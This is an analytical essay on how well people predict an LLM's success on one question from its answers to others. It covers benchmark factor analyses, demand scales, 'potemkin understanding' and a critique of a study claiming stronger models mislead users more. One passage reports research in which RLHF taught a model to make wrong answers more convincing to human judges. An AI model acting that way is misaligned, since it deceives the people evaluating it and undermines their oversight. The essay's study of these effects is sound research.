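| A | 40% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Across the three models, tax and contract scores correlate perfectly, but within each model, getting a tax question right is uncorrelated with getting the paired contract question right. Model B, for example, gets the contract question right in 39 of the 60 pairs where its tax answer is right (65%) and in 26 of the 40 pairs where its tax answer is wrong (also 65%).

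A user who doesn't know which model she has can still learn something about its performance on contract questions from a tax answer. If she thinks A, B and C are equally likely, she expects the model to get 65% of contract questions right. After one right answer about tax, she should expect 69%, because she is now more likely to be using C. But once she has seen enough answers to be sure she is using B, her estimate should stay at 65%, whether or not B gets the next tax question right.

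### Correlation across models

Researchers study correlations across models with *factor analysis* and a close relative, *principal component analysis*. Both start from a table of models and their benchmark scores, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. They then look for one number per model, G, that comes as close as possible to reproducing the whole table:

score of a model on a benchmark ≈ loading of the benchmark × G of the model

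Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. With the scores rescaled so that each benchmark had equal variance, a general factor, G, accounted for 90% of the variance between models.

In larger samples, a general factor explains less of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models. Ilić and Gignac had earlier analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI reports a figure of about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

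| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

In tests of people, according to Krakauer, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. So the participants in the trivia quiz had some reason to expect an AI's abilities to go together more closely than a person's, at least if they were comparing one AI with another.

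Even at 75%, predictions from one benchmark to another can be far off. If all the loadings are equal, 75% implies a correlation of 0.75 between any two benchmarks. If models' scores on a benchmark typically differ from the average by 15 points, predictions of those scores from another benchmark will still typically be wrong by about 10 points.

Some pairs of benchmarks also fit the general pattern badly. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight benchmarks, but only 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro, though few models had scores on both. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor too, but models that did better on a test of common sense than expected from that factor tended to do worse than expected on a test of resistance to popular falsehoods.

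### Why one factor explains so much

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, but warns that release dates affect such figures. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any test.

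Comparing only models of a similar age removes some of this effect. Krakauer made this comparison using four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores. It explained 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. This may mean that LLMs' abilities are becoming more separate, but four models are too few to show it. With four models, the first factor has to explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

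Developers' choices could produce a general factor too. In its essay on "Claudiness", Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation with a "contingent" one. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

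In a deep world, a better model should also be better at tasks that no developer has worked on, such as using the owner's unusual filing system, whereas in a contingent world it might not be. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models high on this factor were better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than expected from their general level, which fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. The factor was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. A better test would be a benchmark of something absent from every model's training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

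A factor analysis also can't detect a strength or weakness that all the models share. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way of evaluating models, explain that an ability that every model has or lacks produces no differences between models, so it explains no variance and doesn't appear as a factor. If every current LLM writes good English and none can tell when a client is bluffing, the analysis will show neither, although the owner of the inbox needs to know both.

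The ADeLe Team also argue that LLMs can't both have only one to three underlying abilities and have jagged abilities. But both can be true if the models are jagged in the same places. Each model would then do some tasks much better than others, but the models would differ from one another mainly in their general level.

### Predicting a single answer

The same model can do very well on one test of mathematical reasoning and very badly on another. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which correctly answered 90.5% of the school word problems in GSM8K but only 13.3% of the olympiad problems in OlymMATH Hard. Even within one benchmark, an average score doesn't show which questions a model will get right.

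They instead describe each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences, each running from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings largely agreed with five people's ratings of a sample. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

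As a simplified example, suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 5, 2). It will probably succeed at a question with demands of (0, 1, 4, 0). It will probably fail one with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. A user who sees the first success and thinks in terms of a single ability and a single difficulty might judge the two questions equally hard and expect the model to succeed at both.

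In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to predict whether each of 15 LLMs would answer a given question correctly. They trained a standard classifier for each LLM on that LLM's past results. The classifier estimated the LLM's chance of success from the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The AUC in the table measures how well the classifier ranked successes above failures.

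| What the classifier had to predict | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it had seen | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 |
| Any question, using only the LLM's average score | 0.50 |

An LLM's successes therefore follow a pattern that partly extends to unfamiliar tasks. The classifier needed thousands of the LLM's answers and 19 numbers for each question to find that pattern, whereas a user has a few answers and her own sense of which questions are alike.

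The questions also ranged from very easy to very hard, which makes successes easier to tell from failures. Emails in one inbox probably vary less in difficulty, so I expect a lower AUC there.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about this work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, but AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions, and this figure is for tasks the classifier had seen. The AUC for unseen tasks was 0.85.

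### Almost the same question

An LLM's success on one question should at least predict its success on a near copy, and it does, though imperfectly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure, on which a model succeeds only if it follows the instruction in all ten of a group of similar prompts. These are the results for instructions about the number of words to write:

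| Model | Ordinary accuracy | All ten right | All ten right if successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 88.0% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 40.0% | 16% |

The last column is the ordinary accuracy raised to the tenth power, which assumes that the ten prompts are equally hard. Both models did much better than that, so a model that succeeds on one prompt is more likely to succeed on similar ones. But if one success guaranteed the others, the two columns before the last would be equal. A user who sees Qwen3-32B keep to a word limit once has some reason to trust it with the next limit, but less than with GPT-5.

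Irrelevant details can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding red herrings to questions from a graduate economics exam lowered the chance of a correct answer by 13 percentage points on average. The drop was 21 points on questions that a model had solved at least half the time without a red herring. Some of that difference is inevitable, since a model that never solves a question can't do worse on it. But users are most likely to trust a model with the kinds of questions it usually solves, and emails from clients often contain irrelevant details.

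### Is what people find hard also hard for LLMs?

A user without 18 scales will probably rely on how hard a question seems to her. This was a poor guide for ChatGPT 3.5, which did about equally well on school mathematics questions that people found easy and hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a closer link in a broader set of older models. They tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and rated each item by how often they expected an average person to fail it. In nearly every case, models did worse on items rated harder for people.

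The range of difficulty may explain the different results. The additions in that study went up to 100 digits, whereas the mathematics questions went only up to the end of high school. Almost any system that makes arithmetic errors will make more of them with 100-digit numbers than with single digits. But Zhou and colleagues also found errors on the easiest items, with few exceptions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty in any of the five areas.

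Results for newer models are also mixed. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares LLMs with people on Dutch word puzzles. Most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong. Three judgments are only a rough measure of difficulty, because if 30% of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 34% chance that three people in a row will fail it. Even so, a user who expected GPT-5.6 Sol to fail those 43 puzzles would usually have been wrong.

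There are also words that most people find and most models miss. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 83% of people found "loll" and "illicit" in word puzzles, while models missed each word 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used slightly different measures. A factor analysis can't detect this kind of shared weakness.

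In everyday reasoning about causes, by contrast, people and LLMs seem to struggle with similar kinds of question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test of 142 people and 46 LLMs. People got 71% right on average, and their scores across 22 categories of question had a correlation of 0.89 with those of one small model, Gemma 4 12B. This correlation is strong, but it is between category averages, which hide disagreements on individual questions.

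A model's training, and how long it reasons before answering, also affect how closely the tasks it finds hard match those people find hard. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used code deliberately made hard to read. Task difficulty for small models trained to reason had a correlation of between 0.30 and 0.47 with difficulty for people, while models trained for coding or for following instructions showed almost no link. Even a correlation of 0.47 means that human difficulty accounts for only about 22% of the variation in how the tasks rank for a model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses error rates from a nationwide exam, found that more computing time for reasoning changes both how many questions a model solves and which ones. A user who switches on a longer reasoning mode may therefore have to relearn where the model fails.

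How hard people find an answer to mark can also be a misleading guide to how well an LLM will mark it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that agreement between human markers on short school answers did not predict how well LLMs would mark them. People disagree when an answer or the marking guide is ambiguous, whereas LLMs are more likely to have trouble with children's spelling, which teachers read easily.

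For most of these tasks, then, how hard a question is for people helps predict how hard it is for an LLM. It can therefore be reasonable to project human difficulty onto an LLM, in Dreyfuss and Raux's terms. But the overlap between human and LLM difficulty varies with the model and the task, and a user can't tell how large it is by looking at the question.

### Research mathematics and puzzles

The strongest models of 2026 show how uneven LLM ability can look to people. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could solve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all of them. When it released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading LLM was 0.5%.

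In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the model's mathematics score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation reported two puzzle scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), because the result depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves.

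| Test | Conditions | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Corrected set of 43 problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness, the same for every developer | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

With the standard harness, the model did far better at research mathematics than at puzzles that ordinary people can solve, but this gap disappeared with the other harness. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because all of them are tested under the same conditions. A user's results will depend on the harness in the product she uses, which she probably knows nothing about. Anyone who learned in March that LLMs can't solve such puzzles needed to revise that belief within six months.

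### Potemkin understanding

The puzzles and the mathematics problems are different tasks, but a model can also explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies these failures, which are harder to anticipate. In one example, GPT-4o explains that in an ABAB rhyming scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't.

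Mancoridis and colleagues start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. An exam can therefore cover a tiny part of what a student might do with a concept and still reveal a misunderstanding. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

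They put this formally. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people hold, including the mistaken ones, and F_l contains all those that LLMs could have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having the correct interpretation:

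if f is in F_h, and f agrees with f\* on every keystone question, then f = f\*

A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation of the concept is not the correct one, f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made a place look prosperous.

A keystone is a valid test of LLMs if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people (F_l = F_h). Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a test built for people is valid for LLMs only if this condition holds, which goes further than their result. A keystone would still work for a model with very strange misunderstandings, as long as each of them made it fail at least one keystone question. But an exam writer who knows only how people go wrong has no reason to expect that, so a pass by an LLM needs separate evidence before it can count as understanding.

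### How often models misapply what they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues measured potemkins in two ways. One method used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers took a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. They then asked the models to use the concepts by deciding whether an example was valid, writing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one to make it valid or invalid. The *potemkin rate* is a model's error rate on these tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

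The other procedure needs no human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them, sometimes with instructions to include a slight mistake. The same model then marks each answer in a fresh conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues count a potemkin whenever the mark doesn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct. They call the result a lower bound, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also mark its own wrong answer as correct.

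They also tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later classified what it had written.

These rates are easy to misread. Someone who guesses between two options is wrong half the time, so for the two-way tasks Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". Halving those figures gives the actual share of errors:

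| Test | Reported rate | Actual share of errors or contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Classifying its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Doubling the error rate is a reasonable way to remove the credit for lucky guesses, but it means that models with a reported rate of 0.55 classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly. The rates for writing and editing are not doubled, and at 40% they are still high for models that had just defined the concepts correctly.

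Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence, in which a model holds conflicting versions of the same concept. This explanation fits some models better than others. When classifying their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time. Yet they made errors at similar rates when classifying other people's examples (27% and 24%). DeepSeek-R1 may have had a consistent but mistaken idea of the concepts, or it may have written examples that were easy to classify.

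### Don't people do this too?

Many students can recite a definition they can't use. A definition may therefore not be a keystone for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it may be failing as people do. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a real keystone may need several questions, and they tested this by adding some. They took only the concepts that a model had defined correctly and for which it had classified several examples correctly, then checked whether it classified ten more correctly. The extra keystone questions helped only modestly.

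However, ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that gets 90% of examples right, with independent errors, will pass only 35% of the time. A person who understood the concept but was occasionally careless would often fail too.

The study needs a human error rate on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. The failed rhyme is a convincing example. But the examples don't show how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with the experts about whether a Reddit post illustrates it. If people disagreed with them 28% of the time, the models' classification errors would not be evidence of a special kind of misunderstanding.

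A larger problem is that the automatic procedure uses one correct answer to a multiple-choice question as its keystone, and a person could often get that right by guessing. A correct answer doesn't show that the person understands the whole concept, so a later mistake doesn't fit the definition of a potemkin. Some mismatches may also have other causes. A model that fails to insert a mistake when told to has followed an instruction badly but may still understand the concept. The 31% is better evidence that models often contradicted their own answers than that they had potemkin understanding.

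All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. If a new employee clearly explains her refund policy to the owner of the inbox, she can be fairly confident that he will apply it sensibly, because she knows how people tend to misunderstand such policies. An equally clear explanation from an LLM justifies the same confidence only if the kinds of mistakes the LLM makes would have shown up in the explanation.

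## Do more capable models mislead people more?

A stronger LLM gives more good answers, and people who see good answers expect more good answers. It could therefore gain trust on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues' best-known claim is that, especially when mistakes are costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 "can do worse on the instances people choose to use them for". MIT's announcement of the work makes a stronger claim, that more capable models "tend to perform worse" than smaller ones when the stakes are high. In the same announcement, Rambachan says that improving models "can almost trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

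The dominance proof showed only that such a reversal is possible. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models from 2023 to find out whether it happens in practice. Their results support a much narrower conclusion than the one that became well known.

### How the score works

The comparison uses pairs of questions. A simulated user sees whether a model answered one question correctly and forms a belief b, between 0 and 1, that it will answer another correctly. If the model does get that other question right, y is 1, and otherwise y is 0. The pair then earns

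y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

If the model is right, the user's score is the probability she gave to its being right. If it is wrong, her score is the probability she gave to its being wrong, multiplied by α, the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. A user who is 80% sure the model is right scores 0.8 if it is and 0.2 × α if it is not.

Vafa and colleagues average this over many pairs, then divide it by the most that anyone could have earned with that model, which is 1 for every right answer and α for every wrong one. They call the result *weighted generalised accuracy*. A user who predicted every right and wrong answer with certainty would score 1. As before, an α of 1 corresponds to a deployment threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 to one of 99%.

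The researchers drew 500 pairs at random from the 16,347 benchmark questions and put the same questions to all eight models. Instead of asking survey respondents to judge these pairs, they used BERT, which had predicted belief changes fairly well in the earlier tests. BERT predicts how likely a belief is to change, but not what the belief is. If it predicted no change, the simulated user kept her prior belief. Otherwise, her belief moved towards one of two survey averages, depending on whether the observed answer was right or wrong.

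### First at 50%, last at 99%

The table lists the models from best to worst at a 50% threshold. Higher scores are better, and the numbers in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | 50% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
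| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

The original table labels the middle column 90%, which seems to be a mistake. A 90% threshold requires an α of 9, and with that α, GPT-4's scores would imply that it got only about 37% of the questions right. The numbers fit a threshold of 95%, which is the label on the corresponding column of a companion table in the appendix. Another column, labelled 95% in the original, seems to belong to a threshold of 98%. The 50% and 99% columns aren't affected.

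GPT-4 scores best of the eight models when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and it still leads when a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm. It comes last only when the harm is 99 times as great, behind even Alpaca, a small model that scores worst when harm and benefit are equal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads people to use them too much.

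### What the 99% column measures

Call the share of questions that a model gets right A. Its score is then

[A × average belief on right answers + α × (1 − A) × average disbelief on wrong answers] ÷ [A + α × (1 − A)]

The scores at different thresholds imply that GPT-4 got about 76% of the questions right. Out of 100 questions, its 76 right answers have a weight of 1 each, and its 24 wrong answers have a weight of 99 each, or 2,376 in total. Wrong answers therefore make up 97% of the weight, and even more for the weaker models, so the 99% column almost entirely measures the average disbelief on questions that the model got wrong.

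GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that the simulated users gave it about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it went on to fail, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, which scored 0.392. (Without the small contribution from right answers, the figures are 63% and 61%.) The reversal is therefore a difference of only one or two percentage points in belief.

The difference arises because GPT-4 gets more of the observed questions right. If the simulated user's belief averages about 64% after a right answer and 59% after a wrong one, all eight scores at 99% can be reproduced to within 0.003. GPT-4's users see a right answer about 76% of the time, so their belief averages 63%. Alpaca seems to have got only about a third of the questions right, so its users' belief averages 61%. The pairs are random and mostly unrelated, so the extra belief in GPT-4 is spread over all the other questions,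 including the ones it fails.

Real people behave similarly. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
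| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

The last column assumes that people bid exactly what they expected to win. Some may have bid less because they disliked the risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Even so, people who saw fewer failures were willing to pay more to use the tool. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference (23 cents against 25), although the researchers had expected people to mind failures on simple diagrams more.

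It is reasonable to pay more for a tool that fails less often. To show that stronger models mislead people, a researcher would have to find that trust rises more than performance does.

### Which model did people overestimate?

In the simulation, trust rose by much less than performance.

| | GPT-4 | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, as the scores imply | about 76% | about 34% |
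| Average belief that it would be right | 63% | 61% |
| Error in the average belief | 13 points too low | 27 points too high |

The estimate of Alpaca's accuracy is rough, but any plausible value is well below 61%. So on average, the simulated users underestimated GPT-4 and badly overestimated Alpaca. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people become overconfident about the largest models in particular.

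The study's appendix repeats the comparison with cross-entropy, the kind of error measure that Vafa and colleagues used to test BERT, and gets similar results. Lower scores are better. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, GPT-4 scores 0.588, the best of the eight models, and Alpaca scores 0.788, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always saying 50%. With an α of 99, GPT-4 is again last, for the same reason as before.

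Normalising by the number of errors hides how much less often GPT-4 misleads users than Alpaca does. Suppose a user trusts each answer with a probability equal to her belief that it is correct. Out of 100 questions, she will trust about 15 of GPT-4's 24 wrong answers and about 40 of Alpaca's 66. As shares of each model's errors, these are 63% and 61%, which don't reflect the fact that GPT-4 made 42 fewer mistakes.

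Leaving out the normalisation wouldn't help, because the formula counts a disbelieved error as a gain. Users of a model that makes more errors have more errors to disbelieve, so Alpaca's lead would grow. The score is a reasonable way to compare two users of the same model, since both face the same errors, but a poor way to choose between models, because the one that makes more errors can score higher.

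The table has no error bars, so it doesn't show which differences could be due to chance. If beliefs vary as little as the reconstruction implies, the random choice of 500 pairs would typically shift a score at 99% by about 0.002. GPT-4's differences from GPT-3.5 (0.003) and Llama-2 70B (0.002) could easily be due to chance, but its difference from Alpaca (0.013) probably isn't. This estimate accounts only for the choice of pairs, not for errors in BERT's predictions or in the survey averages.

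### No one reaches the threshold

The simulated users never choose which questions to ask, so the simulation doesn't show how well models do on the questions people choose for them. The score uses each user's belief directly, so a user who thinks GPT-4 has a 63% chance of answering a question correctly counts as trusting it by 63%. Under the threshold rule, a user who needs 99% confidence wouldn't ask GPT-4 that question, so its wrong answer wouldn't harm her.

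The simulated beliefs are very close together. If they varied widely, the cross-entropy scores would be noticeably worse than the average beliefs imply, and they aren't. For GPT-4, the beliefs typically seem to differ from the 63% average by only two or three percentage points. With a threshold of 50%, users with these beliefs would give every model every question. Human-deployed performance would then equal accuracy, and GPT-4 would score highest by a wide margin. With a threshold of 95% or 99%, they would not use any of the eight models for any question.

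People's real beliefs vary far more than those in the simulation. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, 43% of the estimates people gave for ChatGPT were exactly 100%. The people who gave those estimates are the ones who would use a model when a mistake has serious consequences, and averaging their beliefs with everyone else's removes them from the simulation. They may be badly overconfident about strong models, or they may be right.

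The survey does contain individual cases of misplaced trust. In all three example pairs shown earlier, respondents' confidence rose on the second question, but Llama-2 70B got it wrong. For example, it correctly tracked players' positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical puzzle. Vafa and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how often it occurs or whether it occurs less often with a smaller model.

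A model that gets more answers right also gains a little trust on the questions it gets wrong, so people are slightly more likely to believe each error it still makes. That doesn't mean they believe more errors in total. If a model's error rate halves, the total rises only if the share of errors people believe more than doubles, which is impossible when they already believe 63%. The total could still rise if people asked the better model more questions or harder ones, but a simulation with a fixed set of questions can't test that.

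### Measuring performance above the threshold

A direct test would use individual beliefs. Each respondent would see one of a model's answers and estimate how likely the model is to get another question right. The researcher would keep only the cases in which that estimate reaches the threshold. The share of those cases in which the model answers correctly is its human-deployed performance. The researcher should also report the number of cases, because a model that people trust with only three questions can easily get all three right.

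Both numbers enter into *net benefit*, a measure that medical statisticians use to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth acting on:

net benefit = (right answers used − α × wrong answers used) ÷ all questions

An unused answer counts as zero, even if it is wrong. With an α of 99, net benefit is positive only if more than 99% of the answers used are right. If 300 of 1,000 questions are above the threshold and two of those 300 answers are wrong, the net benefit is (298 − 99 × 2) ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. With four wrong answers, it is −0.1.

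Such a study would need to be large, since two mistakes can change the sign. To distinguish a model that is right on 99% of cases above the threshold from one that is right on 98%, it would need about 1,200 of those cases per model just for the difference to equal two standard errors. The 500 pairs in the original comparison wouldn't be enough even if all of them passed the threshold.

Researchers also rarely know exactly how much harm an error would do. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends scoring rules that average only over the range of thresholds that matter for the decision. In a medical example it re-examines, one such score gives a similar ranking of the options to net benefit at a 5% threshold. For an LLM that drafts tax letters, the range might be 95% to 99%, so its performance at a 50% threshold would be irrelevant.

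### Do people judge other people better?

Vafa and colleagues did use real beliefs in a small test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents' confidence tracked people's success better than it tracked LLMs' success. The analysis used 585 question pairs, with 300 answers from 15 human test-takers. When respondents put the chance of success above 70%, people succeeded more often than LLMs, and when respondents put it below 30%, people failed more often.

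MIT reported that participants "did quite well" at judging people and much worse at judging LLMs, without mentioning that the result is based on 15 people and two kinds of question. Vafa and colleagues more carefully limit the result to "this set of questions, LLMs, and survey-takers".

Even within those limits, the result may not reflect how people generalise from one answer to another. A respondent's posterior belief depends partly on how hard the second question looks to her. If she and the 15 test-takers all found chemistry hard and the puzzles easy, her beliefs will track their success even if she ignores the observed answer. Changes in belief would be a better test, because subtracting the prior removes her opinion of how hard the question is. The study also compares people with LLMs, not large LLMs with small ones, so it can't show whether people misjudge the more capable models more.

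### Evidence from later models

A non-exhaustive search up to October 2026 found no study that repeated the eight-model comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Related studies of trust in stronger models have mixed results, partly because researchers mean different things by "misleading".

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that as measured accuracy rises, users infer that each individual answer is reliable and check less, so the remaining errors do more harm. This is close to Rambachan's remark, and the paper does not measure the effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk from confident errors and finds it lower for the stronger model. It multiplies how often a model is wrong while sounding sure by how often people rely on answers that sound sure. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, and 40% for the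 much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike weighted generalised accuracy, this measure gives a model credit for making fewer confident errors.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing without making a model more capable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the model was trained this way, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model had become no better at either. The participants were judging answers they could see, whereas the human generalisation function concerns questions the model has yet to answer. But a user who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one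 will generalise from it as if the model had succeeded.

Stronger models might also mislead people by failing on questions that people wouldn't think to check. Zhou and colleagues found that models still made errors on easy questions after being scaled up. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that models' internal activity, before they write anything, contains a signal of how hard a question is for them, and that this difficulty differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Neither result shows that people's beliefs about strong models are less accurate than their beliefs about weak ones, because neither study compared those beliefs across models.

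Repeating the original comparison with newer models and the same simulated users wouldn't settle whether more capable models mislead people more. In the reconstruction above, a model that got 95% of the questions right would score about 0.41 at the 99% threshold, higher than any of the eight. Yet the simulated users would still give it a 64% chance of being right on the questions it failed, slightly more than they gave GPT-4. It would rank first only because its wrong answers were rare enough for its right answers to affect the score.

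## How do these beliefs decide where a model is used?

Biswas and colleagues found that people let an AI answer more often when they have more confidence in it. This choice then limits what they can learn about the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux model this loop with a firm that decides where to use AI and learns only from those uses.

The firm has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard for them, and can give each kind to people or to an AI. Using the AI for both is *full adoption*, for one is *partial adoption*, and for neither is *no adoption*. The firm knows how well people do but has to estimate the AI's ability. It also projects fully, assuming that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

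### Choices that can last

To find out which choices can last, Dreyfuss and Raux use the *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, an idea from economics about people who learn with a mistaken theory. A choice is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Given what the firm believes about the AI, no other choice looks better.
- Of all the beliefs that the firm's theory allows, this one best fits the results that the choice produces.

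The best fit doesn't have to be a good one. If the theory is wrong, every belief it allows may fit the results badly.

In the experiment, people got 78% of the easy tasks right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of each. The best choice is therefore to use the AI only for the hard tasks. But a firm that has seen many results and interprets them with the Rasch model, which assumes that success is less likely on harder tasks, would expect the AI to do better on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

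| Where the firm uses the AI | What it sees the AI get right | What it expects on easy tasks (people: 78%) | What it expects on hard tasks (people: 23%) | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks only | 66% | 96% | 66% | Uses the AI for both |
| Easy tasks only | 66% | 66% | 14% | Stops using the AI |
| Both | 66% and 66% | 90% | 42% | Carries on |
| Neither | Nothing | Anything | Anything | May carry on |

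A firm that starts with the best choice, giving the AI only the hard tasks, abandons it. When the AI gets 66% of those tasks right and people get 23%, the firm expects the AI to do even better on the easy tasks and hands those over too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, apart from exact ties, partial adoption is never an equilibrium under full projection, where the firm believes a single ability determines performance on every task. Under that belief, whoever is better at one kind of task must also be better at the other.

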